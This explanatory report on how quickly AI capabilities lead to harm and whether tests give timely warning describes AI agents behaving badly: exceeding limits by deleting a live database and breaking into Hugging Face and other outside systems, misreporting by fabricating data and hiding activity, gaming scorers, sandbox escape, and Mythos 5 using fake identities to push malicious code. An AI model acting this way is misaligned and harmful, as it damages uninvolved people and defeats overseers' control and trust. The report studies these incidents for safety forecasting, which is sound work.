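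All of this makes the recorded lags too long, though other errors shorten them. Developers and intelligence agencies may have had an ability well before anyone demonstrated it in public, and a company that reports the "first" case of something has a reason to emphasise its model's role.

The choice of rows also matters, because the table can include only abilities that someone has already misused. If researchers had demonstrated ten abilities in 2024, criminals might have used three of them by the end of 2026, after an average of 20 months. Each of the other seven would already have gone unused for more than 20 months, so the average for all ten would be unknown but certainly longer than 20 months.

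## How soon have agents caused harm that nobody asked for?

Agents were accidentally damaging people's work by July 2025. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, though nobody had told them to. Anthropic had described similar behaviour in one of its own models about three months earlier. The most serious accidents so far happened during tests, and mostly involved models or settings that the public could not use.

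### Accidents in ordinary use

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. After nine days, he told the agent to freeze the code. It deleted the app's live database anyway, wiping records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The agent also made up data and claimed that recovery was impossible, according to SFist (2025). But Replit recovered the records, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, so the lasting damage was small.

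The timing of this accident depended on when people started letting agents work on live data. Deleting a database takes very little skill, so better measurements of agents' abilities would not have helped predict the accident.

In February 2026, an agent proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. The AI Incident Database dates the episode to 11 February. In a summary that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Malicious AI*, Shambaugh calls it the first case of its kind.

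The harm here was an attempt to damage one person's reputation. Nobody knew who owned the agent, and the owner may have asked for the attack, which would make it misuse rather than an accident. A commenter on Schneier's blog pointed out that outsiders cannot tell whether the agent acted alone unless they see its prompt.

METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by large developers' agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The cases include agents going against what users wanted, escaping from tests and fabricating results. A forecaster cannot turn that count into a rate without knowing how many tasks agents attempted over the same period.

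### The Hugging Face intrusion

ExploitGym is a test with 898 problems. In each, an agent must write working attack code for a known software flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never intended to release. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published in August.

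| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from start of intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet and fails | −64 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time, an internal team sees some of the activity | −46 |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that they need not stop it | −14 |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down | −6 |
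| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | −4 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own models were involved and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

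Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. These counts are approximate because the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

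The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

Much of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no solution. The test has 898 problems, including 198 that no model has solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly a way to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that agents could exploit it to get passing scores.

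Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion within two days at most, and the company had shut the agents out by 13 July. OpenAI took nine days to connect the intrusion with its own models, and did so partly by luck. Its investigation began with an alert on 19 July about agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, and that activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had found an OpenAI address during its own investigation, so the companies would probably have made the connection eventually.

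Nine days understates the delay, because OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. The June alert came two weeks before the intrusion, and around 26 May an internal team had noticed agents using the internet without permission, 55 days before OpenAI made the connection. Staff noticed the behaviour fairly quickly, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance. OpenAI now says some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

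Those early signals were also part of the cause. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents had the message board and internet access. Training sometimes rewarded such workarounds, which made the model more likely to use them again.

### Accidents that came to light later

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported three incidents from its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth. In all four, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

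| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped once it recognised that they were real |

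The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, about six months before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic did not find it until August, about seven months later. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant records. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the harm lag counted from release is negative.

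### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

UK AISI also had an accident, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on one of two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
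|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, so under the OECD's definitions this was a hazard rather than an incident.

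Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its 43 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Even that range assumes the runs were independent, which they were not entirely, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The other five models did not go out of bounds in any run, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that misbehaved in 7% of runs would still have about a 4% chance of completing 44 runs without doing so.

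An alert on the morning of 28 July led AISI to the activity, and it stopped every run within an hour. The detection lag was therefore up to three days, almost all of it before the alert. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring because AISI did not monitor the tests as they ran. AISI has since searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar cases, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

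AISI had made such behaviour easier. It had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also implied that the challenge could not be solved within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

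### The October replays

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case for AISI with simulated tools, so that nothing could reach the real internet. When an agent works for hours, its scaffold periodically replaces the long record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary Mythos 5 had at the point of attack, added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue.

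Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. With an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when asked directly, it usually said after only about four edits that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Most of the other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. A safety test that only asks a model what it should do could therefore badly underestimate how often the model will cause harm during a long task.

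To see how common the behaviour was, the researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios with a hacking task and an outsider whom the agent could attack. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
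| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but a much larger share of their runs included a statement that the model might be in a test of its behaviour. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs did. The researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's tool results were simulated, and its reasoning described them as fabricated in 89% of runs, which makes its figure hard to interpret too.

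The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. When Anthropic re-created a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. That 30% is 30 to 100 times AISI's figures for the same two models. Mythos 5 did worst of the Claude models tested in both sets of experiments, so the results are useful for comparing models, but neither set gives a rate that a forecaster could apply to agents in everyday use.

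### From laboratory warning to real event

Researchers had seen parts of this behaviour before. About ten years ago, OpenAI published work on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. METR had also caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests in June 2026.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it warned that it had seen the model act recklessly, for example by searching for users' credentials. In a test described by Claw Times, a simulated user asked the model to try to escape its sandbox, and it succeeded. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, that the most worrying behaviour had emerged only after staff began using the model, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out.

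| Laboratory warning | Real event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, about 2016 | Hugging Face intrusion, 11 July 2026 | About 10 years |
| Mythos Preview's reckless actions, 7 April 2026 | Opus 4.6 break-in, January 2026 | About −3 months |
| Mythos Preview's reckless actions, 7 April 2026 | Hugging Face intrusion, 11 July 2026 | 95 days |
| Mythos Preview's reckless actions, 7 April 2026 | AISI incident, 25 July 2026 | 109 days |
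| GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, June 2026 | Hugging Face intrusion, 11 July 2026 | Under 6 weeks |

The ten-year lag helps little with forecasting, because the early work concerned a general tendency in systems that could not have broken into anything. The other warnings gave at most three or four months' notice and came from models about as capable as those that later caused trouble. The warning for the January break-in came too late. As with deliberate misuse, the table can include only warnings that came true, so it does not show how often a laboratory warning leads to a real event.

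Measuring the time from public release to harm would have missed both July events. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack has no release date. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 to selected partners since 9 June, 46 days before AISI's incident began, but never to the public. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but both OpenAI and AISI ran it without the usual safeguards.

### Did the warnings predict the form?

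The laboratory evidence predicted that agents would cheat, hunt for credentials and ignore limits when a task was hard. The finding closest in form to the two events came from AISI itself, which reported in July that all five leading models it had tested tried to cheat on its hacking tests, in 8% to 14% of runs, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Attacking a system other than the intended target was one of the most common methods. AISI published this in the same month as both events, which left little or no time to act on it.

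The July events went beyond the warnings in several ways. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which tests of a single agent could not have shown. AISI had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

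Anthropic says its checks before release did not show that Mythos 5 could misbehave this severely. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether the internet was real and had no solution within the rules. It has since added one, but the next accident may well be of a different kind.

None of these warnings gave a probability or a deadline. They were good reasons to expect some kind of trouble, but nobody could have used them to predict that a company like Hugging Face would suffer an intrusion by July.

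### Were the tests to blame?

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* argues that people were responsible throughout, because they trained the models to find security weaknesses, gave them a hacking test and removed safeguards that might have contained them. OpenAI's later experiments support part of this argument. Agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers get. Anthropic likewise thinks its incidents are unlikely to recur in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyber attack.

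This is a good reason not to apply the test rates to office work, but the events still belong in a record of harms. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, and its losses were the same whatever the cause. Developers also have to test their strongest models with safeguards off to learn what the models can do, so tests are one of the first places where a new ability can cause harm.

Even a 100-fold reduction may not be enough when a company runs agents in such numbers. It would cut the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face to seven. The real effect could be larger, because agents recruited one another through the message board, and seven might never have started an attack. But a single agent caused each of Anthropic's incidents.

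Evidence from Anthropic and AISI counts against the argument that the models simply mistook the real internet for part of the exercise. Anthropic made a similar argument in July, when it called its incidents closer to operational failures. It withdrew that judgment in September, after finding that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating their targets as simulated. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 kept attacking in situations where it would say, if asked, that the target was real.

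OpenAI and AISI have tightened network access during tests, which should make accidents of this kind rarer. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Companies are also giving agents longer tasks and more access in ordinary work, where an agent can delete a database even when no hacking test is running and no safeguard is missing.

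## Can the date of a first harm be estimated from capability data?

Test scores can help show that a harm has become possible and roughly how much more likely it now is, but they cannot predict the date it first happens. In the studies below, forecasters think a dangerous new capability would make a given disaster about two to seven times as likely. They disagree far more about how likely the disaster was to begin with. But for accidents, a tenfold error in the risk moves the expected date by only about a year, as long as use of agents keeps growing fast.

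### From a test score to a sum of damage

AI developers usually add safeguards when a model's test results pass a capability threshold. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that such a threshold measures only the source of the risk. It leaves out who would misuse the model, against whom, and with what result. Their method, developed at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, multiplies four quantities:

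expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, that an attack has six steps with a 60% chance of success each, and that each successful attack costs the victim $200,000. About 93 of the 2,000 attempts succeed, causing $19 million of damage. If AI raises the chance of success at each step to 70% and brings in 50 more gangs, the damage nearly quadruples to $71 million, although no single input has risen by more than half.

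Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind, for attacks ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They first estimated each quantity for attackers without useful AI. They then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty on one of two hacking tests, Cybench or BountyBench. BountyBench uses 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

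Nine security experts each estimated ten quantities for ransomware attacks on small firms at five levels of difficulty, making 50 estimates per expert. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed one another's reasoning in an online workshop, then estimated again. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's range, multiplied the values together, and repeated the process to produce a spread of possible damage.

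This took too long to do nine times, so Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts for the other models. In seven of the nine, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all for amateur phishing. For espionage and for ransomware against large firms, it seemed to reduce it. The simulated experts did expect the AI tools of the time to hinder skilled attackers, but the reduction may be largely an artefact, because they also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the ones they were shown for attackers without AI. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

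The simulated experts may also have been too cautious in general. Murray and colleagues could compare them with human experts on ransomware attacks against small firms. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of each step were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate. The human experts also disagreed more about quantities such as the damage as the imagined AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

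To get a date from such a model, a forecaster has to predict when AI will reach each test score. The study took 55% on Cybench as the state of the art, but the best score had reached 82% by the end of 2025.

New kinds of attack are harder to forecast. If nobody carries out an attack today, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and any percentage increase on zero is still zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to pick absolute numbers instead, which are much harder to justify. Their models are therefore better suited to forecasting the growth of known crimes than the date of a new one.

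### What is a given attacker still missing?

Choosing absolute numbers requires asking who could carry out the attack at all. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an actor's distance to harm as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the harm would be. The rungs are the actor's expertise, money, equipment, materials and helpers. A state or criminal group starts with many of these, and AI can add some of the others.

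SaferAI's formula treats a missing requirement as a step with no chance of success. For example, an AI that explains uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges. As with self-replication, the whole ability can arrive suddenly once the last requirement is met, even if test scores have risen smoothly.

Agents can carry out most of the steps by themselves in hacking, where the whole operation takes place on computers. Biology also requires materials and hands-on skill. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Writing a plan is only one step, though, and in a laboratory trial with 153 novices, AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the practical work.

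This approach helps a forecaster work out which actors will be able to do something first, but not when, because it doesn't estimate how many months a missing step delays them.

### How likely is harm once the capability exists?

Forecasters can also estimate how high the risk would be if AI had a given capability, and separately estimate when AI will have that capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* did this in 2025 with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and a 1.5% chance if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

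Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. But the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already reached it.

This mistake affects the forecast of harm too. Someone who gives 0.3% mainly because the capability seems years away should move towards 1.5% on learning that it exists. But an early pass might mean that the test was easier, or less relevant to making a weapon, than the experts had assumed, in which case 1.5% is too high.

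The laboratory trial gives some support to the second reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict its results. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted three core tasks in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 12% of those with only the internet and 27% of those who also had AI would complete all three. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with AI.

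Forecasters predicted AI models' result on a written test years too late, and greatly overestimated how much practical help models from roughly the same period would give. The written test was a poor guide to the ability that matters for harm. Even so, after learning the trial's results, forecasters lowered their median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

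In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. That average implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, with no such epidemic in most years. It helps a government decide how much to spend on prevention, but it is almost no help in predicting when an epidemic would happen. Even at a constant 1.5% a year, it would take 46 years for the chance of at least one epidemic to pass 50%.

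Estimates are more useful for computer worms, which are programs that spread by themselves, because there is some history to check them against. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) argues that the hardest part of building a destructive worm is the "elite exploit", an attack on widely used software that gives extensive control of a machine without its user clicking on anything. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months, attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, which did roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively.

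Halstead and Righetti asked a small group of experts and superforecasters how likely a computer worm was to cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. They told respondents to assume that an AI model let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits within three months, and that anyone could download the model without safeguards. The table compares the answers with the biological estimates.

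| Study | Disaster | Without the assumed capability | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Epidemic in 2028 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 times |
| GovAI | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker, per year | 0.15% | 1.0% | 7 times |
| Parry and colleagues, if 25% of novices with AI succeed | Outbreak in 2028 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2 times |
| Halstead and Righetti, experts | $10 billion worm in 2026 | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 times |
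| Halstead and Righetti, superforecasters | $10 billion worm in 2026 | about 5% | 15% | 3 times |

The estimates for worms imply a rough date. If the annual chances stayed constant, the chance of at least one such worm would pass 50% about 16 months after the capability arrived, using the experts' figure, or a little over four years after, using the superforecasters'. The median expert expected the capability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both forecasts predate Claude Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti say both dates now look conservative. They do not think the condition has been met, because nobody has publicly released a model of that class without strong safeguards.

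### A worked example: the first serious accident

Accidents allow a more direct calculation, because a developer can count how many times agents run. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose agents make one million runs a month, the number of runs doubles every four months, and one run in 100 million does serious harm. If N is the number of runs a month at the start, q the chance of harm per run and d the doubling time in months, the expected number of harmful runs in the first T months is

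E = N × q × (d / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1)

The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−E), which reaches 50% when E equals ln 2, or about 0.69. Solving for T gives

T = d × log₂(1 + (ln 2)² / (N × q × d))

With these numbers, T is about 15 months. By then agents have made 69 million runs in total.

If developers made each run one-tenth as likely to cause harm, agents would have to make 693 million runs before the chance of a first harm reached 50%. But agents would be running so often by then that the extra 624 million runs would take only another 13 months.

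| Growth in use | Chance passes 50% | With each run ten times safer | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 months | 693 months | 52 years |
| Doubles every 8 months | 22 months | 47 months | 25 months |
| Doubles every 4 months | 15 months | 28 months | 13 months |

Growth reduces the gain because the monthly risk is the number of runs multiplied by the risk of each, and at this pace the number of runs grows tenfold in 13 months. To keep the monthly risk from rising, developers would have to halve the risk per run every four months, an eightfold reduction each year. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues point to US aviation rules, which require catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. A fixed limit of that kind for agents would still let accidents grow as fast as agent use.

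Even if every input is right, luck makes the date of a first harm quite uncertain. In the original example, the accident has a 10% chance of happening within six months and a 10% chance of taking more than 21 months.

### Where the calculation breaks down

In practice, nobody knows the risk per run. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in 100 million, a developer would need about 300 million runs without serious harm. If the true risk were exactly one in 100 million, the developer would have a 5% chance of completing that many runs without serious harm.

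Past incidents are not much better for estimating rates. Halstead and Righetti count two data-destroying worms since 2009 that did at least $1 billion of damage, and derive an annual chance of about 13%. With only two events in 17 years, the true figure could be between about 1% and 35%. Both worms also relied on the same leak, so they are closer to one event than two. Some disasters have no comparable precedent. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid would have to cause 10,000 times as much disruption as any grid cyberattack so far.

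Forecasters can use expert judgment where capability data is not enough, but the estimates are imprecise. When Parry and colleagues asked experts for the probability of an outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. In the worm study, the upper ends of the 90% intervals for expected damage were 10 to 100 times the lower ends.

The formula also assumes that runs fail independently. Agents that share a model, a network or a message board can fail together, as about 700 OpenAI agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. If harmful runs always came in groups of 700 and the average risk per run stayed the same, accidents would be 700 times rarer but far larger. The chance of at least one would pass 50% after 52 months instead of 15.

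A shared flaw can also make the average risk misleading. Suppose every agent uses the same model, which has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that makes one run in ten million harmful. Without the flaw, the model is harmless. The average risk per run is still one in 100 million, but the chance of an accident cannot exceed 10% until the developer changes the model.

Deliberate attacks fit the formula worst. Ordinary use can double without any increase in the number of criminals. Because criminals can tolerate frequent failure, a safeguard that makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed may delay them by only a few hours. Attackers can also keep an exploit secret and choose when to use it. If an attack becomes profitable, more people will try it, so the quantities in SaferAI's formula do not change independently.

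Defenders respond as well. Individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, until better security made this much harder. Halstead and Righetti expect AI that can write exploits to increase risk most in the first two weeks to three months after release, before users have installed the resulting fixes. Defenders might start to benefit after six to 12 months, as software that AI has checked replaces older versions. According to GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, AI's overall effect on cybercrime could be beneficial.

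SaferAI's models leave all of this out by holding defences constant, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. If Halstead and Righetti are right, the risk from any one capability rises quickly and may then fall, whereas in the worked example it keeps growing. Defenders who use the adaptation buffer well could lower the peak risk.

### Which conclusions survive?

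For accidents, the delay from a safety improvement can be estimated more reliably than the date itself. If each run becomes f times safer, the delay is close to d × log₂ f, where d is the time it takes use to double. This delay doesn't depend on the number of runs or the risk of each. Even when agents fail in groups of 700, a tenfold improvement moves the date from month 52 to month 65, again a delay of 13 months. For the same reason, a wrong estimate of the risk has a limited effect on the date. If the true risk per run in the original example were ten times higher, the chance of an accident would pass 50% in month 5, and if it were ten times lower, in month 28. These estimates all assume that use keeps doubling every four months.

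The conditional studies provide better evidence for a moderate increase in risk than for any particular level of risk. Their ratios differ by a factor of about three, while individual forecasters' probabilities can differ by a factor of hundreds. But the agreement among the five results in the table is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped run the surveys behind four of them, and the respondents in the worm study had read an earlier version of Halstead and Righetti's own analysis.

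The observed lags for deliberate harm already suggested counting from the date when attackers can easily get a capability, rather than from a test score or first demonstration. The 2017 worms support this, since harm followed less than two months after the exploits became free to everyone. Those exploits were ready-made, however, so an AI that only helped hackers write their own would probably lead to harm more slowly.

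## Can tests of new models give warning in time?

Tests can alert a developer to a dangerous ability before the public gets the model, but usually only after the model exists, and often after the developer's own staff have begun using it. METR's latest estimate is that the length of task agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, it more than triples in six months. A developer that tests only every six months, and acts only once a model has passed the danger threshold, will often act late.

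### What the safety frameworks promise

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. The developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay the model if necessary. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls this an if-then commitment. At least 12 developers have published safety policies, most of which set such thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

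OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for hacking ability. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before release. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too. The company runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores, called "indicative thresholds", will count as a sign that a model has reached one of these levels. A committee of its leaders reviews the results and can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials.

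| Developer | When it must test or report | Fixed interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before any deployment that could plausibly cross a new threshold, including major internal agents | None |
| Anthropic | Regular risk reports, plus a separate analysis when a model is significantly more capable or risky | 3 to 6 months between reports |
| Google DeepMind | Before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again after a substantial change | None |

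The Anthropic row comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, and the Google row from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI added a second framework in May 2026 to meet new laws, but still calls the older one the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic once had a stricter testing schedule. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff would not rush (Anthropic, 2026). Its present deadline applies to reports. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use is significantly riskier than any it has analysed publicly. This deadline does not limit how long an ability can go unnoticed, because the 30 days start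 only once Anthropic has made that decision.

A warning also commits Anthropic to less than it used to. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic now says it can't make this promise alone, because less careful developers might continue and determine the pace of development.

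### How much agents improve between tests

If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(i/d) between tests that are i months apart.

| Time between tests | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval to six months in 2024, horizons were doubling about every six months, so they would have doubled between tests. At the newer pace, testing every three months allows as much growth between tests.

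If a crossing is equally likely at any point between two tests, it goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. With six months between tests, the average delay is three months and the longest is six.

These figures describe the best model a developer has at any time. A single model does not improve on its own after training, so a developer that fully tested every version before anyone used it would not need to schedule tests by date. None of the three frameworks commits a developer to that. Google comes closest. It runs a lighter check on various versions after a round of later-stage training, but repeats the full assessment only if that check suggests a large enough change.

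### A simulation of late warnings

Even a test run on time can miss a model crossing a capability threshold. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulated how this happens when testers are short of money.

Bova first forecast ability at three-month intervals from 2025 to 2030, using METR's original doubling time of seven months. Each forecast gives a logistic curve like the ones METR fits, and Bova assumed that all of the forecast curves are equally steep.

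In METR's data, a task that takes people twice as long typically costs about twice as much for a model to attempt.

Bova then defined a full test as one with tasks spread evenly across levels of difficulty, from those the model completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10%. If success rates fall with task length as steeply as METR's software results imply, a full test for a model with a 16-hour horizon needs tasks ranging from about 75 minutes to 206 hours.

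A tester who cannot afford all of this drops the hardest tasks first. If b and u are the shortest and longest tasks in the full test, and the tester has a fraction f of the full budget, the longest task left is

b + f × (u − b)

The longest task is 104 hours with half the budget, 22 hours with a tenth, and under 12 hours with a twentieth. That last figure is shorter than the horizon the tester is trying to measure. Most of the money goes on the longest tasks, so they are tempting to cut.

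The simulation draws random tasks from the remaining range, has the imagined model attempt them, and scores the results in two ways. It repeats this process many times to see how often each score reaches the threshold for a horizon of 2^20 seconds, or about 291 hours.

One method, which METR uses, fits a logistic curve and reads the horizon from it. The other sums the success rates at each level of difficulty, giving harder levels more weight. Bova argues that developers who set a threshold as a percentage of tasks solved implicitly do something similar, because the percentage means little without a judgment of how dangerous the tasks are.

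The logistic estimate detected crossings at about the right time, even on a small budget. The weighted score worked only with nearly the full budget. With less, it detected crossings late and was more likely to miss them entirely.

An invented test with five levels shows why. The last two columns describe a model exactly at the threshold.

| Level | Weight | Success rate | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
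| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |

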